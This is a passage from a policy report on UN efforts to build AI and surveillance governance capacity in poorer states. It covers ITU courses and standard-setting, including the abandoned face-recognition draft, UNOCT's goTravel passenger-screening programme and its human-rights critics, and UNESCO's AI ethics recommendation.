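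Some of the training is closer to AI safety practice. The ITU lists AI governance, innovation, negotiations, open source and human rights as the subjects of its in-person sessions, and two of these five plainly concern how to limit harm. The online catalogue reaches far more people, but no published figure shows how many of its courses cover testing, oversight or when to refuse a system. At its launch, the coalition promised training in generative AI, machine learning and the use of AI for sustainable development, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *ITU, others rally to close AI technical skills, access gap*. CADE's *ITU launches global AI Skills Coalition to bridge expertise gap* adds that officials from developing countries would get special courses on governance and ethics.

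The coalition's partners write its courses, and the founding partners included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the consultancy Cognizant. ITU's *The AI Skills Coalition* describes the coalition's first public meeting, where a Microsoft manager presented a survey in which 79 percent of business leaders saw AI as a way to speed up careers. The article then recommends a Microsoft tool for learning AI skills.

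These companies know the technology well, and a UN agency with a small training budget could hardly produce 180 courses alone. But Amazon and Microsoft sell the cloud services that many AI systems run on, so officials who learn AI from their material are also potential customers. I expect such courses to be accurate about how to use AI but to include little on when not to use it. The coalition has a five-person steering committee to keep its work "globally relevant and inclusive", which is different from checking it for commercial bias. Some partners have less to sell, such as the East African Community, a founder, and EqualAI, which joined later and advises organisations on governing AI. The ITU could ask partners like these to write the courses on buying AI.

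Like ICAO's fellowship figures, the number of people trained is very weak evidence of safer practice. One of the interior ministry's technicians could finish a good course and still have no say in the camera contract. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, has said that the measure of progress will be how many lives and livelihoods AI skills transform. That is better than counting learners, but it would still not count a ministry that learned enough to reject the cameras. The ITU could find such cases by writing to its government learners six months after the course and asking whether they had since tested, delayed or refused a system.

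### Courses for officials

The ITU's training for governments is smaller and fits the problem better. The ITU reports on the project's website that it and the UN Development Programme have trained more than 2,800 officials from over 100 countries since 2023, with EU funding. The budget is €4 million over four years and the target is 5,000 people, or €800 each. The project has so far trained an average of fewer than 30 officials per country, and its courses cover digital government in general, including AI.

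In June 2026 the ITU and ReSPA, the Western Balkans' regional school of public administration, held a five-day course in Sarajevo called "AI governance in practice" (ReSPA, 2026). The participants came from the Western Balkans, Ukraine, Moldova and Armenia. These are middle-income countries, but several have small administrations that must regulate the same products as Germany does. The ITU had also planned to give the course in Africa, Asia and the Americas.

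The most promising plan is a joint programme that the ITU and UNESCO launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Its goals are to improve public-sector AI skills, strengthen an online learning system and support a network of schools of public administration, according to the official invitation (ITU, 2026). At the launch, the director of the ITU's development bureau said he hoped the curriculum would include risk assessment, procurement and the evaluation of effects on human rights (text of the speech, ITU, 2026). The interior ministry lacks almost exactly these skills, and few general AI courses explain what to put in a contract with a vendor.

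The programme also aims to train teachers at national institutes, who would then train other officials. Unlike the benefits of a fellowship abroad, which are often lost when the fellow leaves, this training could continue despite staff turnover. It depends on the institutes having teachers to spare and on ministries sending officials. The director asked governments to make the training mandatory.

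The programme is five months old and its launch speech ended with an appeal for partners and money, so it is too early to look for results. UNESCO has announced a third round of a joint course for public-sector leaders, with participants from more than 20 countries, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. The ITU's web page for the programme lists trustworthy AI and data governance among its subjects, along with AI for courts, health and social protection. The list does not include procurement, though it may well come up under another heading. If the course designers leave it out, officials will learn principles for AI but have to negotiate with vendors without training in procurement.

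### The AI for Good Lab

The day after it launched the UNESCO programme, the ITU announced the AI for Good Lab, which helps developing countries set up their own AI facilities. The Lab combines policy advice, training and a "sandbox" of shared computers, data and software for trying out AI systems. It builds on sandbox projects with Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe, according to ITU's *AI ambition to action*. Several of these countries are poor, and only two or three have much of an AI industry, so this part of the ITU's work reaches low-capacity states more clearly than the online courses do.

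The ITU's *AI for Good Lab Concept Note* (2026) sets out a schedule of about ten months. A government writes to the ITU, names a contact person and confirms its budget. Officials and other participants get 12 hours of training on AI readiness and then learn to use the sandbox. Local teams build projects, and the country presents the results in the ninth month. The ITU supplies computing time, while the country pays for events, equipment, and ITU staff's travel and time on the project.

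The ITU announces a partnership only once it has received the country's contribution, and the states with the least capacity are also the least able to pay. The sandbox countries will presumably find donors, but a ministry without a sponsor won't get past the letter. Asking poor countries to pay may still be sensible, because governments tend to take more interest in projects that cost them something.

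The sandbox could do a great deal for safety because it lets people try AI under local conditions before anyone relies on it, a test the interior ministry can't run on its cameras. However, the ITU's plans are for health, farming, education and transport, and its concept note doesn't mention policing or use the word "safety". The ITU wants countries to present successes such as new datasets, start-ups, winners of programming contests and the adoption of standards. Rejecting an unreliable tool isn't one of the listed successes, and it earns no points on INTERPOL's readiness questionnaire either.

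The Lab also encourages countries to build AI on ITU standards, so what they get from it depends partly on how the ITU writes those standards.

### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU calls its technical standards Recommendations. A member government or company starts one by sending a written proposal to a study group, a committee of specialists in one field. If the group accepts the proposal, it opens a "work item" and appoints editors, who revise the text from meeting to meeting as members comment. The process typically takes about two years. In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, the international lawyer Wouters cites members of ITU delegations who observed that companies increasingly write the standards.

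There are two ways to approve the result. In the fast process, the study group consents to the text and the ITU posts it for a last round of comments. If nobody raises a serious objection, it becomes a Recommendation. The traditional process is for subjects with policy or regulatory consequences. The study group determines that the text is ready, the ITU consults governments, and the governments decide at a later meeting, where any one of them can block it.

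Most texts take the fast process. At a meeting in January 2022, the study group on multimedia sent 29 texts through it and approved two by the traditional process (ITU, 2022). Approval through the traditional process is not assured. Of the 20 texts that the same group put through it between 2022 and 2024, seven became Recommendations, 11 were unfinished and passed to the next period, and governments did not approve two, one on machine vision in drones and the other on remote driving (ITU, 2025).

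The choice of approval process matters a lot to a state with few engineers. Under the fast process, a standard passes unless somebody raises a problem, so a government that doesn't read drafts in effect agrees to them.

### Why a voluntary standard can still bind

States do not have to use ITU Recommendations. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours industry-led standards, argues in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that this makes a bad Recommendation fairly harmless. It reasons that if the United States and Britain refused to accept a standard for ethnic profiling, firms would stop using it, knowing it was useless in important markets.

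This argument works for products that sell mainly in rich countries, but surveillance cameras have large markets elsewhere. Wouters cites a 2019 estimate that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, 36 of which had joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Uganda had recently bought face-recognition cameras from Huawei, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. American disapproval would not have deprived the sellers of these customers.

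A Recommendation can become compulsory in practice. A regulator without engineers may copy it into national rules, and World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. An official writing a tender may require it because that is easier than writing a specification. A lender or supplier may make it a condition of a loan or sale. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Axios that China offered poorer countries equipment and money on condition that they used its standards (*China's move on face-recognition standards*, 2019).

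If the bus station tender requires the cameras to follow an ITU standard on video surveillance, a vendor whose staff edited that standard will find it easy to comply. The minister can then truthfully announce that the cameras meet a United Nations standard. But meeting the standard does not show how many innocent travellers the system flags, because a standard of this kind lists the functions a system should have and the ITU has not tested the product.

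It is uncertain how often developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy. The usual evidence is a remark in the Financial Times by Richard Wingfield, then head of legal at Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online. *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reports him saying that African states tended to go along with China and the ITU because they lacked the resources to develop standards themselves. The article also attributes to experts the broader claim that developing countries commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. These are informed opinions, and nobody seems to have counted the laws or contracts. One example suggests that adoption may be less common. In 2012 the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection (reading the contents of internet traffic as it passes), with an option for inspecting encrypted traffic. ITIF, which strongly disapproves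 of the standard, can't tell who uses it.

### The face-recognition draft

The best-known dispute over an ITU standard for AI became public on 1 December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked drafts. Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

By then the face-recognition draft was two years old. Its work item dates from November 2017, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). ITIF reports that the draft required a system to store the facial features it detected in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. The draft also suggested that police could examine people in public places, employers could confirm attendance, and the authorities could compare a national list of fugitives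 with a local population database to find people in hiding.

Some of this has an ordinary purpose. Police may want to search for a scar that a witness remembers, and systems from different makers need a common format to exchange pictures. Axios compared this to the MP3 standard, which lets a recording play on any device but doesn't regulate what people record. However, the database used to search for scars could also be used to search for everyone of a particular race. China was already using face recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and a UN standard that included race among its stored features would have made such a search look like a normal function.

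Human rights lawyers objected that the draft went beyond engineering into policy, because it recommended uses for the technology. Others criticised how the ITU worked. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, which defends free expression, said that hardly any experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection attended ITU standards meetings, according to Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023). The ITU department responsible for study groups agreed that civil society and consumer groups rarely came. These groups find it hard to contribute from outside because only members can see drafts. Even now, only ITU account holders can open the October 2019 version, ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* (2019).

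The draft never became a standard. In March 2020 the study group moved it to the traditional process, which let any government block it, and confirmed the change that June. In April 2021 a member proposed dropping it and the group agreed to stop work (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2021). The public entry doesn't name the governments or companies that pressed for this. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, was the ITU's Secretary-General at the time, so having a Chinese national in that post evidently didn't guarantee China's companies their standard.

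I see this as a partial success for the ITU's rules. The slower process worked once people knew what was in the draft, but they learned that from a leak to a newspaper, two years into the drafting. Without the leak, the fast process probably would not have stopped it.

### What the ITU adopted instead

The ITU kept working on surveillance after it dropped one draft. In May 2019 it had published *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), which covers systems that analyse huge amounts of video to detect events and predict what will happen. Two days before the leak became public, it approved a general standard for surveillance cameras, *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019), which is still in force. In March 2022 it adopted a narrower text on how intelligent surveillance systems manage their communications, *Requirements for communication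 resource management in intelligent visual surveillance systems* (2022).

Dahua's *Proposal to initiate a new work item on requirements of algorithm training* (2021) called for a standard on training the algorithms in surveillance systems. The company submitted it to the same April 2021 meeting that dropped the face-recognition draft. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), which shares two editors with the face-recognition draft, has been in progress since 2018. The ITU still listed it as under study in March 2025, with low priority, and it is on the fast process. Police can use vehicle recognition to follow a journalist by her number plate, much as they can use face recognition to follow her.

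ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* sets out the responsible group's new mandate for 2025 to 2028. It gives market growth as a reason for the work, citing a forecast that sales would rise from $37 billion in 2018 to $68 billion in 2023. Its 18 study topics include "security and privacy aspects" and how to test and rank software that analyses video. Work on testing could give small ministries a common benchmark like the one the IAEA wants for reactor software. Whether it helps the bus station will depend on whether the test includes faces like those of the people who use the station.

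### More than 470 AI standards

In a November 2025 submission to a UN commission, the ITU (2025) counted over 470 AI standards, either published or in development. Some of the unfinished ones will probably end up like the face-recognition draft.

The ITU doesn't state how many of its AI standards concern safety. It gave the commission 13 examples of its standards work. One, on how to tell whether images and recordings are authentic, is mainly about preventing harm from AI. Another would be used to measure AI's greenhouse gas emissions. The rest are largely about using AI for tasks such as running networks, monitoring radio signals, helping farmers and warning of disasters. The ITU picked these examples to show the range of its work, so they aren't a reliable guide to the share that concerns safety, but they suggest that safety in the sense of testing and human oversight is a small part of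 the total.

The texts at a January 2025 meeting of ITU's multimedia group included one on evaluating software that detects how a driver is behaving, according to ITU's *Executive summary* (2025). Such a standard would help a transport ministry check whether the software notices a driver falling asleep, but it would not help anyone decide whether a general-purpose model is safe. ITU's closest approach to frontier AI is a new focus group on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) announced the group in July 2026. It will work on agents' digital identity and on keeping their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. Focus groups prepare ideas, and a study group would still have to turn them into a Recommendation.

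Small regulators can use an ITU database to look for better standards elsewhere. It brings together AI standards from seven organisations, including the industry-led bodies that ITIF prefers, according to ITU's *AI for Good 2026*. A ministry would still need someone who knows which standards to trust.

### Does membership give poor states a voice?

Almost every state belongs to the ITU, which often cites this as the reason developing countries can shape AI there. Formally they can, because Malawi's objection counts as much as China's under the traditional approval process. That gives Malawi more say than it would have in a body where engineers from large companies do most of the talking.

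States need staff to use that power. At its January 2022 meeting, the multimedia study group dealt with 117 contributions from members and 404 other documents in under two weeks, and it is only one of several study groups. The interior ministry's four technicians, who also maintain the email system, could not read them all even if they did no other work. China sends the largest delegation to the study groups, and Huawei has reportedly made some 2,000 proposals on subjects including 5G, cybersecurity and AI, according to Wouters. Companies have no formal vote, but they can still write the first draft of a standard.

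When a government can't use its vote well, others may also try to win that vote for their own purposes. ITIF reports that when Huawei proposed a new design for the internet's basic protocol in 2019, China used telecoms projects to build support for it in Africa. European countries and the United States eventually stopped the proposal. ITIF is not neutral about China, and African governments may have had their own reasons to want a different internet. Still, the governments that spotted the problem and organised against it had specialists available to do so.

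Outsiders could read drafts on behalf of weaker states if the ITU published them. A report by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2023) examined why standard-setting bodies find it hard to take account of human rights, and recommended changes. The Czech Republic passed the report to the ITU's Council, which governs the organisation between conferences, but only for information, so the Council had nothing to decide.

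A regional organisation might be the quicker remedy. The African Telecommunications Union already coordinates its members' positions before large ITU conferences and has a sandbox project with the ITU. If it employed two or three engineers and a lawyer to read every draft on surveillance and warn its members, the members could ask for a text to move to the traditional process well before it was finished. They would share these experts, as five Caribbean islands share aviation inspectors, which would cost far less than giving each ministry its own. The ITU's courses could help train the experts.

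## Passenger data: a UN programme that gives states screening software

The ITU specifies what a surveillance system should do and leaves companies to build it, but the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) gives governments the software itself for screening airline passengers. Its program, goTravel, compares passengers with watchlists and flags others whose bookings fit a suspicious pattern. ICAO and INTERPOL are partners, so sector bodies here help to spread a capability as well as advice on using it.

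UNOCT has planned to add AI to goTravel, but the evidence so far concerns ordinary software that follows human-written rules. That evidence is relevant to AI mainly because the same problem arises in both cases. When a government is given a powerful tool, nobody outside can see how the government uses it.

### What an airline knows about a passenger

Airlines send governments two kinds of data. Advance passenger information (API) consists of the traveller's name, date of birth, gender and nationality, taken from the machine-readable lines in a passport, along with the flight. A passenger name record (PNR) is the booking itself, which can include the date of the reservation, the billing address, the phone number, the travel agent, the baggage, the seat and the other people on the booking. Airlines devised PNRs to transfer travellers between carriers on long journeys, and much of the content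 is what somebody typed into a form.

API lets border officers look for people who are already on a list, and PNR also lets them look for people nobody suspects yet. If a woman flies to a conference with three colleagues, on tickets that a foreign foundation paid for, her record connects her with the colleagues and the foundation. Police could use a record like that to look for a trafficker's accomplices or to find out who funds an opposition newspaper.

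### How screening became a duty

The *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur* (October 2023) traces how collecting this data became a duty for governments. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor, wrote it as the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. The table follows her account.

| Date | Step | What it asked of governments |
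|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Security Council Resolution 2178 | Make airlines supply API, to detect travel by people on the Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list |
| December 2017 | Resolution 2396 | Require API, and develop the ability to collect and analyse PNR, to prevent and investigate terrorism |
| February 2018 | Amendment 26 to ICAO's Annex 9 | Meet binding standards for API systems |
| 2019 | Resolution 2482 | Use the data to find links between terrorists and organised crime, at home or abroad |
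| February 2021 | Amendment 28 to Annex 9 | Meet binding standards for PNR |

Annex 9 of ICAO's rules covers border formalities. A state that can't meet an ICAO standard must tell ICAO, which makes the standard firmer than the ITU's voluntary Recommendations. Governments that never sat on the Security Council thus acquired a duty to screen passengers and a specification for doing it.

In five years, the purpose of collecting passenger data grew from spotting people on one sanctions list to investigating organised crime. The Council also told states in every resolution to respect human rights, but Ní Aoláin points out that it left the methods to ICAO, whose standards she calls largely technical. The standards do cover some rights, such as a passenger's right to see and correct their data.

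*Precog in a Box*, published by Papers, Please!, an American group that campaigns for the freedom to travel, gives a harsher account. It describes a twenty-year campaign by the United States and its allies, with the Security Council and ICAO as "policy laundering proxies". The United States and the EU required API before the UN asked other states to, which is consistent with this account. But governments also had a real problem in 2014, when thousands of people were travelling to join armed groups in Syria and Iraq, and the order of events doesn't establish what the sponsors intended.

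### Four kinds of help

Many governments could not do what the Council asked. Ní Aoláin found that even in 2023 almost no African state had a system for either kind of data. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Countering Terrorist Travel Programme in May 2019 to fill such gaps. Sri Lanka and Iraq were among the first to sign up, according to The National's *UN unveils plan to detect travelling foreign fighters with new software*. By 2025, according to UNOCT's *Countering Terrorist Travel Programme*, the programme was giving full assistance to 69 states, with money from donors including the EU, the Netherlands, Qatar and the United States.

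UN staff first assess a country, partly through a questionnaire, and write a plan for it. The help then has four parts.

First, lawyers from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) help a government draft legal rules on who may collect passenger data, why, and for how long. *Mid-Term Independent Joint Evaluation United Nations Countering Terrorist Travel Programme* (Allan, Khan and Cullis, 2023) counts 39 meetings on legislation in 2021, with eleven states and the Caribbean regional body CARICOM.

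UNODC and UNOCT then help set up a passenger information unit, the office that receives the data, analyses it and alerts the police or customs. They train its staff and arrange visits, often online, to units in countries such as Finland and Belgium.

ICAO leads the third part, which connects the unit to airlines. Each airline must learn where to send its data, in what format and how long before departure. ICAO also promotes the practice to its members. ATC News' *Webinar on Seamless Travel and Law Enforcement* (2026) announces a November 2026 ICAO broadcast on using passenger data and biometrics to improve "targeting quality".

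The last part is goTravel itself, which the Dutch government developed and donated to the UN in 2018. INTERPOL helps to link the software to its databases, and a government that turns on this link can automatically check every passenger against them.

UNOCT lets a government test the software once it has a draft law, but wants the law in force before live use. This sequence is a strength, and it resembles the IAEA's for a first reactor. A technician can install the software within hours, but the other steps take longer. Mongolia joined the programme in 2020, passed its law in January 2023, opened its unit that December and had goTravel fully working in January 2025, according to HSToday's *Mongolia Uses UN Passenger Data System to Identify Smuggling, Drug Trafficking*.

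The pricing resembles the free face-recognition offer made to the interior ministry. According to UNOCT's *goTravel FAQ*, most governments signing up from 2026 pay nothing for the first year, then between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for support, depending on the size of their economy. Those in the top band pay $350,000 a year from the start. The UN makes no profit and, unlike the vendor, asks for a law first. But the state runs the system on its own servers, and its own staff install UNOCT's quarterly upgrades. The ministry's four technicians would have to protect several years of everyone's travel records as well as run the email system.

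### How goTravel picks people out

The program can match names and passport details against watchlists. It can also apply risk indicators, UNOCT's term for rules that describe a suspicious booking. A unit might write a rule that flags anyone who buys a one-way ticket in cash less than two days before flying to a city near a war zone. According to the United Nations' *goTravel Software Solution*, analysts can also graph the connections between passengers to find relationships that nobody had recorded.

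UNOCT supplies the tools for writing rules, and each government decides what the rules contain. Most of the controversy comes from this division of labour.

### The Special Rapporteur's objections

Ní Aoláin accepted that passenger data has legitimate uses in criminal investigations. She mainly objected that the UN had no control over how governments used the system it gave them. Governments don't have to tell UNOCT which risk indicators they apply. No UN agency sees the passenger data, and goTravel has no mechanism for the UN to stop a search. The only condition she could find for keeping the software after the free period was paying the fee.

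If a government put an investigative journalist on its watchlist as a terrorism suspect, goTravel would treat her the same way as a real suspect. It would alert the unit when her airline sent in her booking, before she reached the airport, and show who was travelling with her. Many states define terrorism so loosely that the listing might be legal.

The UN can't see what happens afterwards, so it matters a great deal which states it helps. Since 2013, UN policy has required an agency to assess the risk before it supports a country's security forces, and has forbidden the support if there are substantial grounds to expect grave abuses. Ní Aoláin saw unpublished documents on UNOCT's assessments and doubted that they were thorough. Officials from the country concerned answered questions about their own laws and abilities, often by video call, and she found no sign that anyone asked local human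 rights groups. The UN's human rights office and its refugee agency were not among the partners at the launch. The human rights office could give a briefing if a partner asked, but had no part in the negotiations.

Her strongest evidence was the list of countries on the way to receiving goTravel, which included Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Mali, Tajikistan and Sudan. The Security Council restricts arms supplies to Sudan's government, and the army had seized power there in October 2021. Allan and colleagues record that by October 2022 the programme had reviewed Sudan's draft regulations, met its officials about targeting, and begun to install a test version. Privacy International (2022), a British campaign group, wrote to UNOCT that it understood Sudan had signed a memorandum with the programme, but Sudan is not among the six signatories that Allan and colleagues list for 2021.

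Azerbaijan, which jails journalists, also had a working test version of the software by October 2022 and had received help with targeting, according to Allan and colleagues. This help went much further than UNICRI's interview about police AI.

Ní Aoláin also objected on legal grounds. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice restricted the kind of system the UN was promoting. It ruled that governments may analyse PNR only to combat terrorism and serious crime, using criteria they set in advance and review regularly. It also barred self-learning AI from this analysis, because it might be impossible to tell why a program had flagged someone.

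Screening also poses a risk to asylum seekers. Someone fleeing persecution may travel on inconsistent papers with money from a relative abroad, and risk indicators are designed to flag both. If an airline refuses to board them, they never reach an official who could hear their reasons.

She asked the UN to pause the rollout and hold an independent review that included its human rights and refugee agencies. She warned of risks but did not identify anyone whom a government had harmed with goTravel. Only Norway and Botswana were fully using the software at the time. A government that the UN turned away could buy similar software from a company, probably with fewer conditions. That is a fair argument for offering legal advice widely, but a weaker one for giving Sudan the software.

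### Why profiles mostly flag innocent people

Ní Aoláin knew of no formal review of goTravel's accuracy. Even a very accurate profile can produce more false matches than correct ones when it looks for something extremely rare.

Suppose 10 million people fly into a country each year and ten of them are terrorists. Even if the country's risk indicators were remarkably good, flagging nine of the ten terrorists and only 1 percent of everyone else, they would still flag about 100,000 people who are not terrorists.

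Share of flags that are correct = terrorists flagged ÷ (terrorists flagged + innocent people flagged) = 9 ÷ 100,009

That is about one in 11,000. If each check took ten minutes, the work would keep about ten officers busy all year. The table shows what happens as the indicators improve.

| Innocent travellers flagged | Number a year | Terrorists flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a terrorist |
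|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 9 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | about 1 in 2 |

A flag is about as likely to be right as wrong only in the last row, and no profile built from travel bookings is likely to come near that accuracy. There are too few terrorists to learn from, and they can change how they book.

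The real numbers may be of a similar size. UNOCT says that 99 percent of passengers pass without a manual check, which it presents as good for privacy. Seven countries processed over 63 million records in the first nine months of 2025. If 1 percent of those led to a check, that would be 630,000 checks, or about 2,300 a day. This is a rough estimate, since one journey can produce several records and some matches come from watchlists.

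Ní Aoláin seems to overstate how many air travellers face needless extra checks. She cites a German government estimate that profiling succeeded in 0.1 percent of cases, and concludes that 99.9 percent of all air travellers face such checks. If one flag in a thousand is correct, then 99.9 percent of flagged travellers are innocent, but most travellers are never flagged.

The harm from a false flag depends on what happens to the traveller. If an officer only glances at a screen, the harm is small. If travellers miss flights or spend a night in a cell, 100,000 mistakes a year are intolerable. Flags are also more often correct for more common crimes. With 10,000 smugglers among the 10 million travellers, the first set of indicators would be right about one time in twelve, which a customs service might find useful. Units therefore have a practical reason to look for more than terrorists, and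 Resolution 2482 gave them room to do so.

### What the UN says in reply

UNOCT's *goTravel* describes safeguards that address several of these criticisms. Before receiving help, a government must agree in writing that its use of the programme will comply with human rights and refugee law. It gets legal advice and prepares a privacy impact assessment. UNOCT trains a data protection officer in each unit to review the staff's work. The software deletes records when the period set by national law ends. It makes no decisions by itself, since an official must assess every match.

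The software has some built-in protections. Staff have to enter a reason before they create a watchlist or a risk indicator, and the software logs everything they do. It also filters out sensitive details such as meal preferences, which can reveal a passenger's religion, so units can't write rules about them. Staff from UNOCT and UNODC took the subject to a border security trade event in April 2026, and World Border Security Congress' *UNOCT/CT Workshop* (2026) lists a session there on reconciling passenger data with human rights law.

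These measures would help a conscientious government a great deal. Norway, for example, has courts and newspapers that could use the logs. But in the journalist's case, an analyst would type "terrorism inquiry" as the reason, and the officer reviewing it would work for the same state. The government also sets the deletion period.

UNOCT describes the written agreement as legally binding. Ní Aoláin calls such undertakings unenforceable, and Allan and colleagues agree that the programme can't enforce governments' promises. Both descriptions can be true, because a promise may be legally binding even if nobody has the means to check that the state keeps it.

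UNOCT presents its lack of access to passenger data as a protection, and few travellers would want the UN to hold their records. But UNOCT could oversee the units without seeing personal data. It could require each unit to report the text of its risk indicators, the number of people they flagged and the outcome of each flag, and withhold the quarterly upgrades from any government that refused. This would be mild pressure, because the old version would keep running, but it is more than UNOCT has now.

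Ní Aoláin herself doubts that UN agencies have the staff or expertise for permanent monitoring. If she is right, the main protection left is screening countries before they receive the software, which is the part she found least convincing.

### The 2023 evaluation

The UN had commissioned a review before her paper came out, in which Allan and colleagues, three outside consultants, judged the programme successful. They praised the cooperation between agencies and found that human rights had been a core concern in legal advice and training. Of the trainees who answered their survey, 87 percent rated the coverage of human rights as good or better.

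Ní Aoláin objected that UNOCT and UNODC, two of the organisations running the programme, had hired the evaluators and managed their work. She thought a review of a programme that so clearly affects rights should have been fully independent, and regretted that nobody had consulted her.

The methods give her objection some support. The programme's managers drew up the initial list of people to interview. The evaluators chose from it at random, added names that interviewees suggested, and spoke to 40 people. Neither of the planned visits, to the programme's office in Budapest and to the Philippines, took place. The survey went to 180 people who had attended the training, and 45 replied. These samples were unlikely to include travellers, or lawyers who had challenged a border decision.

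One of the evaluation's questions was how the programme had applied the UN's human rights due diligence policy. The chapter that should answer it covers training, legal help, data protection and the number of women taking part, but not whether any country had failed the screening or what the evaluators thought of Sudan.

Ní Aoláin goes too far in saying that the evaluators endorsed the programme "without reservation". They reported that it had no proper method for monitoring results, no central register of risks and little contact with civil society, and they wanted more training on human rights. They found no fully functioning unit that the programme had created, so they could not have judged how governments use the system. Their assessment covers meetings, drafts and courses, which are the outputs that sector bodies most often count.

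UNOCT responded in 2023 that it was assessing how to monitor compliance once goTravel was in use. In its later descriptions, each country's own officials are still responsible for that monitoring.

### Seven countries in operation

Privacy International's longer study of the programme, *Travellers' surveillance* (December 2024), calls the untargeted collection of travellers' data a form of mass surveillance. It asks UNOCT to suspend the rollout until UNOCT can show that it is able to monitor governments' use of goTravel and withdraw the software after abuse. It also wants a human rights risk assessment before any help begins, with local groups taking part, much as the EU's Ombudsman had asked of European surveillance aid. Other requests would take little effort, such as publishing the model legal provisions that UNOCT gives to governments so that outside lawyers could check them. Privacy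 International shared a draft with UNOCT, and the two have kept talking.

UNOCT has continued the rollout, but slowly. By December 2025 seven countries were fully using goTravel: Botswana, Georgia, Luxembourg, Moldova, Mongolia, Norway and the Philippines. The number was still seven in August 2026. None of the seven is a low-income country, but four more countries were joining, including Sierra Leone, which is low-income.

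Sudan, Mali, Azerbaijan and the other states that most worried Ní Aoláin are not on either list. UNOCT's conditions may have kept them off, which would be to its credit, but war or a shortage of staff and money could equally explain their absence. Outsiders can't tell which, because UNOCT does not seem to have published the name of any country it refused or its reasons for refusing.

The most detailed results come from Mongolia. HSToday reports that in 2026 the country's unit helped to find about $10 million in undeclared cash, eight people wanted under INTERPOL notices and a fugitive whom police had sought for 30 years. Authorities also intercepted 446 grams of methamphetamine. They estimate that they detected around $200 million in smuggling at the country's border points, but it isn't clear how much of that the unit found. Seven airlines, which carry about 90 percent of Mongolia's international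 commercial air traffic, supply the data.

These are concrete gains for a state that used to handle passenger data largely by hand, and they are better evidence than a count of trainees. They mostly concern smuggling and wanted people, as expected from the arithmetic. The eight wanted people were presumably found by matching names against a list, which does not depend on profiling. Such matches are only as reliable as the list, and Ní Aoláin notes that governments have used INTERPOL's notices against dissidents. The report does not give the number of travellers the unit wrongly flagged, so nobody can tell whether the risk indicators work better than an experienced customs officer.

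### The AI features

When Ní Aoláin wrote in 2023, UNOCT expected future versions of goTravel to support machine learning that would analyse behaviour and flag people nobody had identified before. She thought this would make existing problems worse. A system that learns from past arrests can pick up the prejudices of the police who made them, and a traveller can hardly challenge a result that even specialists struggle to explain.

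Judging by its public statements, UNOCT has not built these features. In December 2025 it said that AI was "currently not available" in goTravel but might come in the next generation of the software. It said that any such tool would work under supervision, with officials checking its results, and that units could not rely on models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. It also said that it was studying the risks of bias and of attackers tampering with the data. It does not seem to have announced any AI feature since.

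That is a more cautious position than in 2023. The governments that use goTravel decide together what UNOCT should develop next, and one of them, Luxembourg, must follow the EU court's ban on self-learning systems. AI would not remove the base-rate problem either, because there are very few terrorists to train a model on.

However, UNOCT's caution applies only to its own software. Ní Aoláin found nothing in goTravel's design to stop a unit from passing its records to someone else. A government with five years of travel data on its own servers could load that data into any AI system it bought, and UNOCT would have no way of knowing.

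## UNESCO: an ethics recommendation and national readiness assessments

UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and UNESCO has a long questionnaire that governments can use to see how far they are from meeting it. It does not distribute software, as UNOCT does, or audit regulators, as ICAO does. It works more directly with poorer states than any other general AI forum, since its staff and consultants spend months on a single country. The evidence is all about AI, but it consists mostly of laws, plans and reports, with very little on how AI systems perform in use.

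### What 193 governments agreed

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* on 23 November 2021. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data protection, gender and the environment. Governments apply it "on a voluntary basis".

Fewer governments negotiated the text than adopted it. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states took part in the sessions in April and June 2021, so about 90 did not. The United States was not a member at the time and attended as an observer.

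The recommendation's best-known sentence is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them according to the rating. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* called this a ban. It also quoted Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, as saying that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights, though she named no country. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members include states known to use AI for mass surveillance.

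Those states gave up little by agreeing, because the text is voluntary and defines neither term. The interior ministry could argue that cameras at two bus stations are not mass surveillance.

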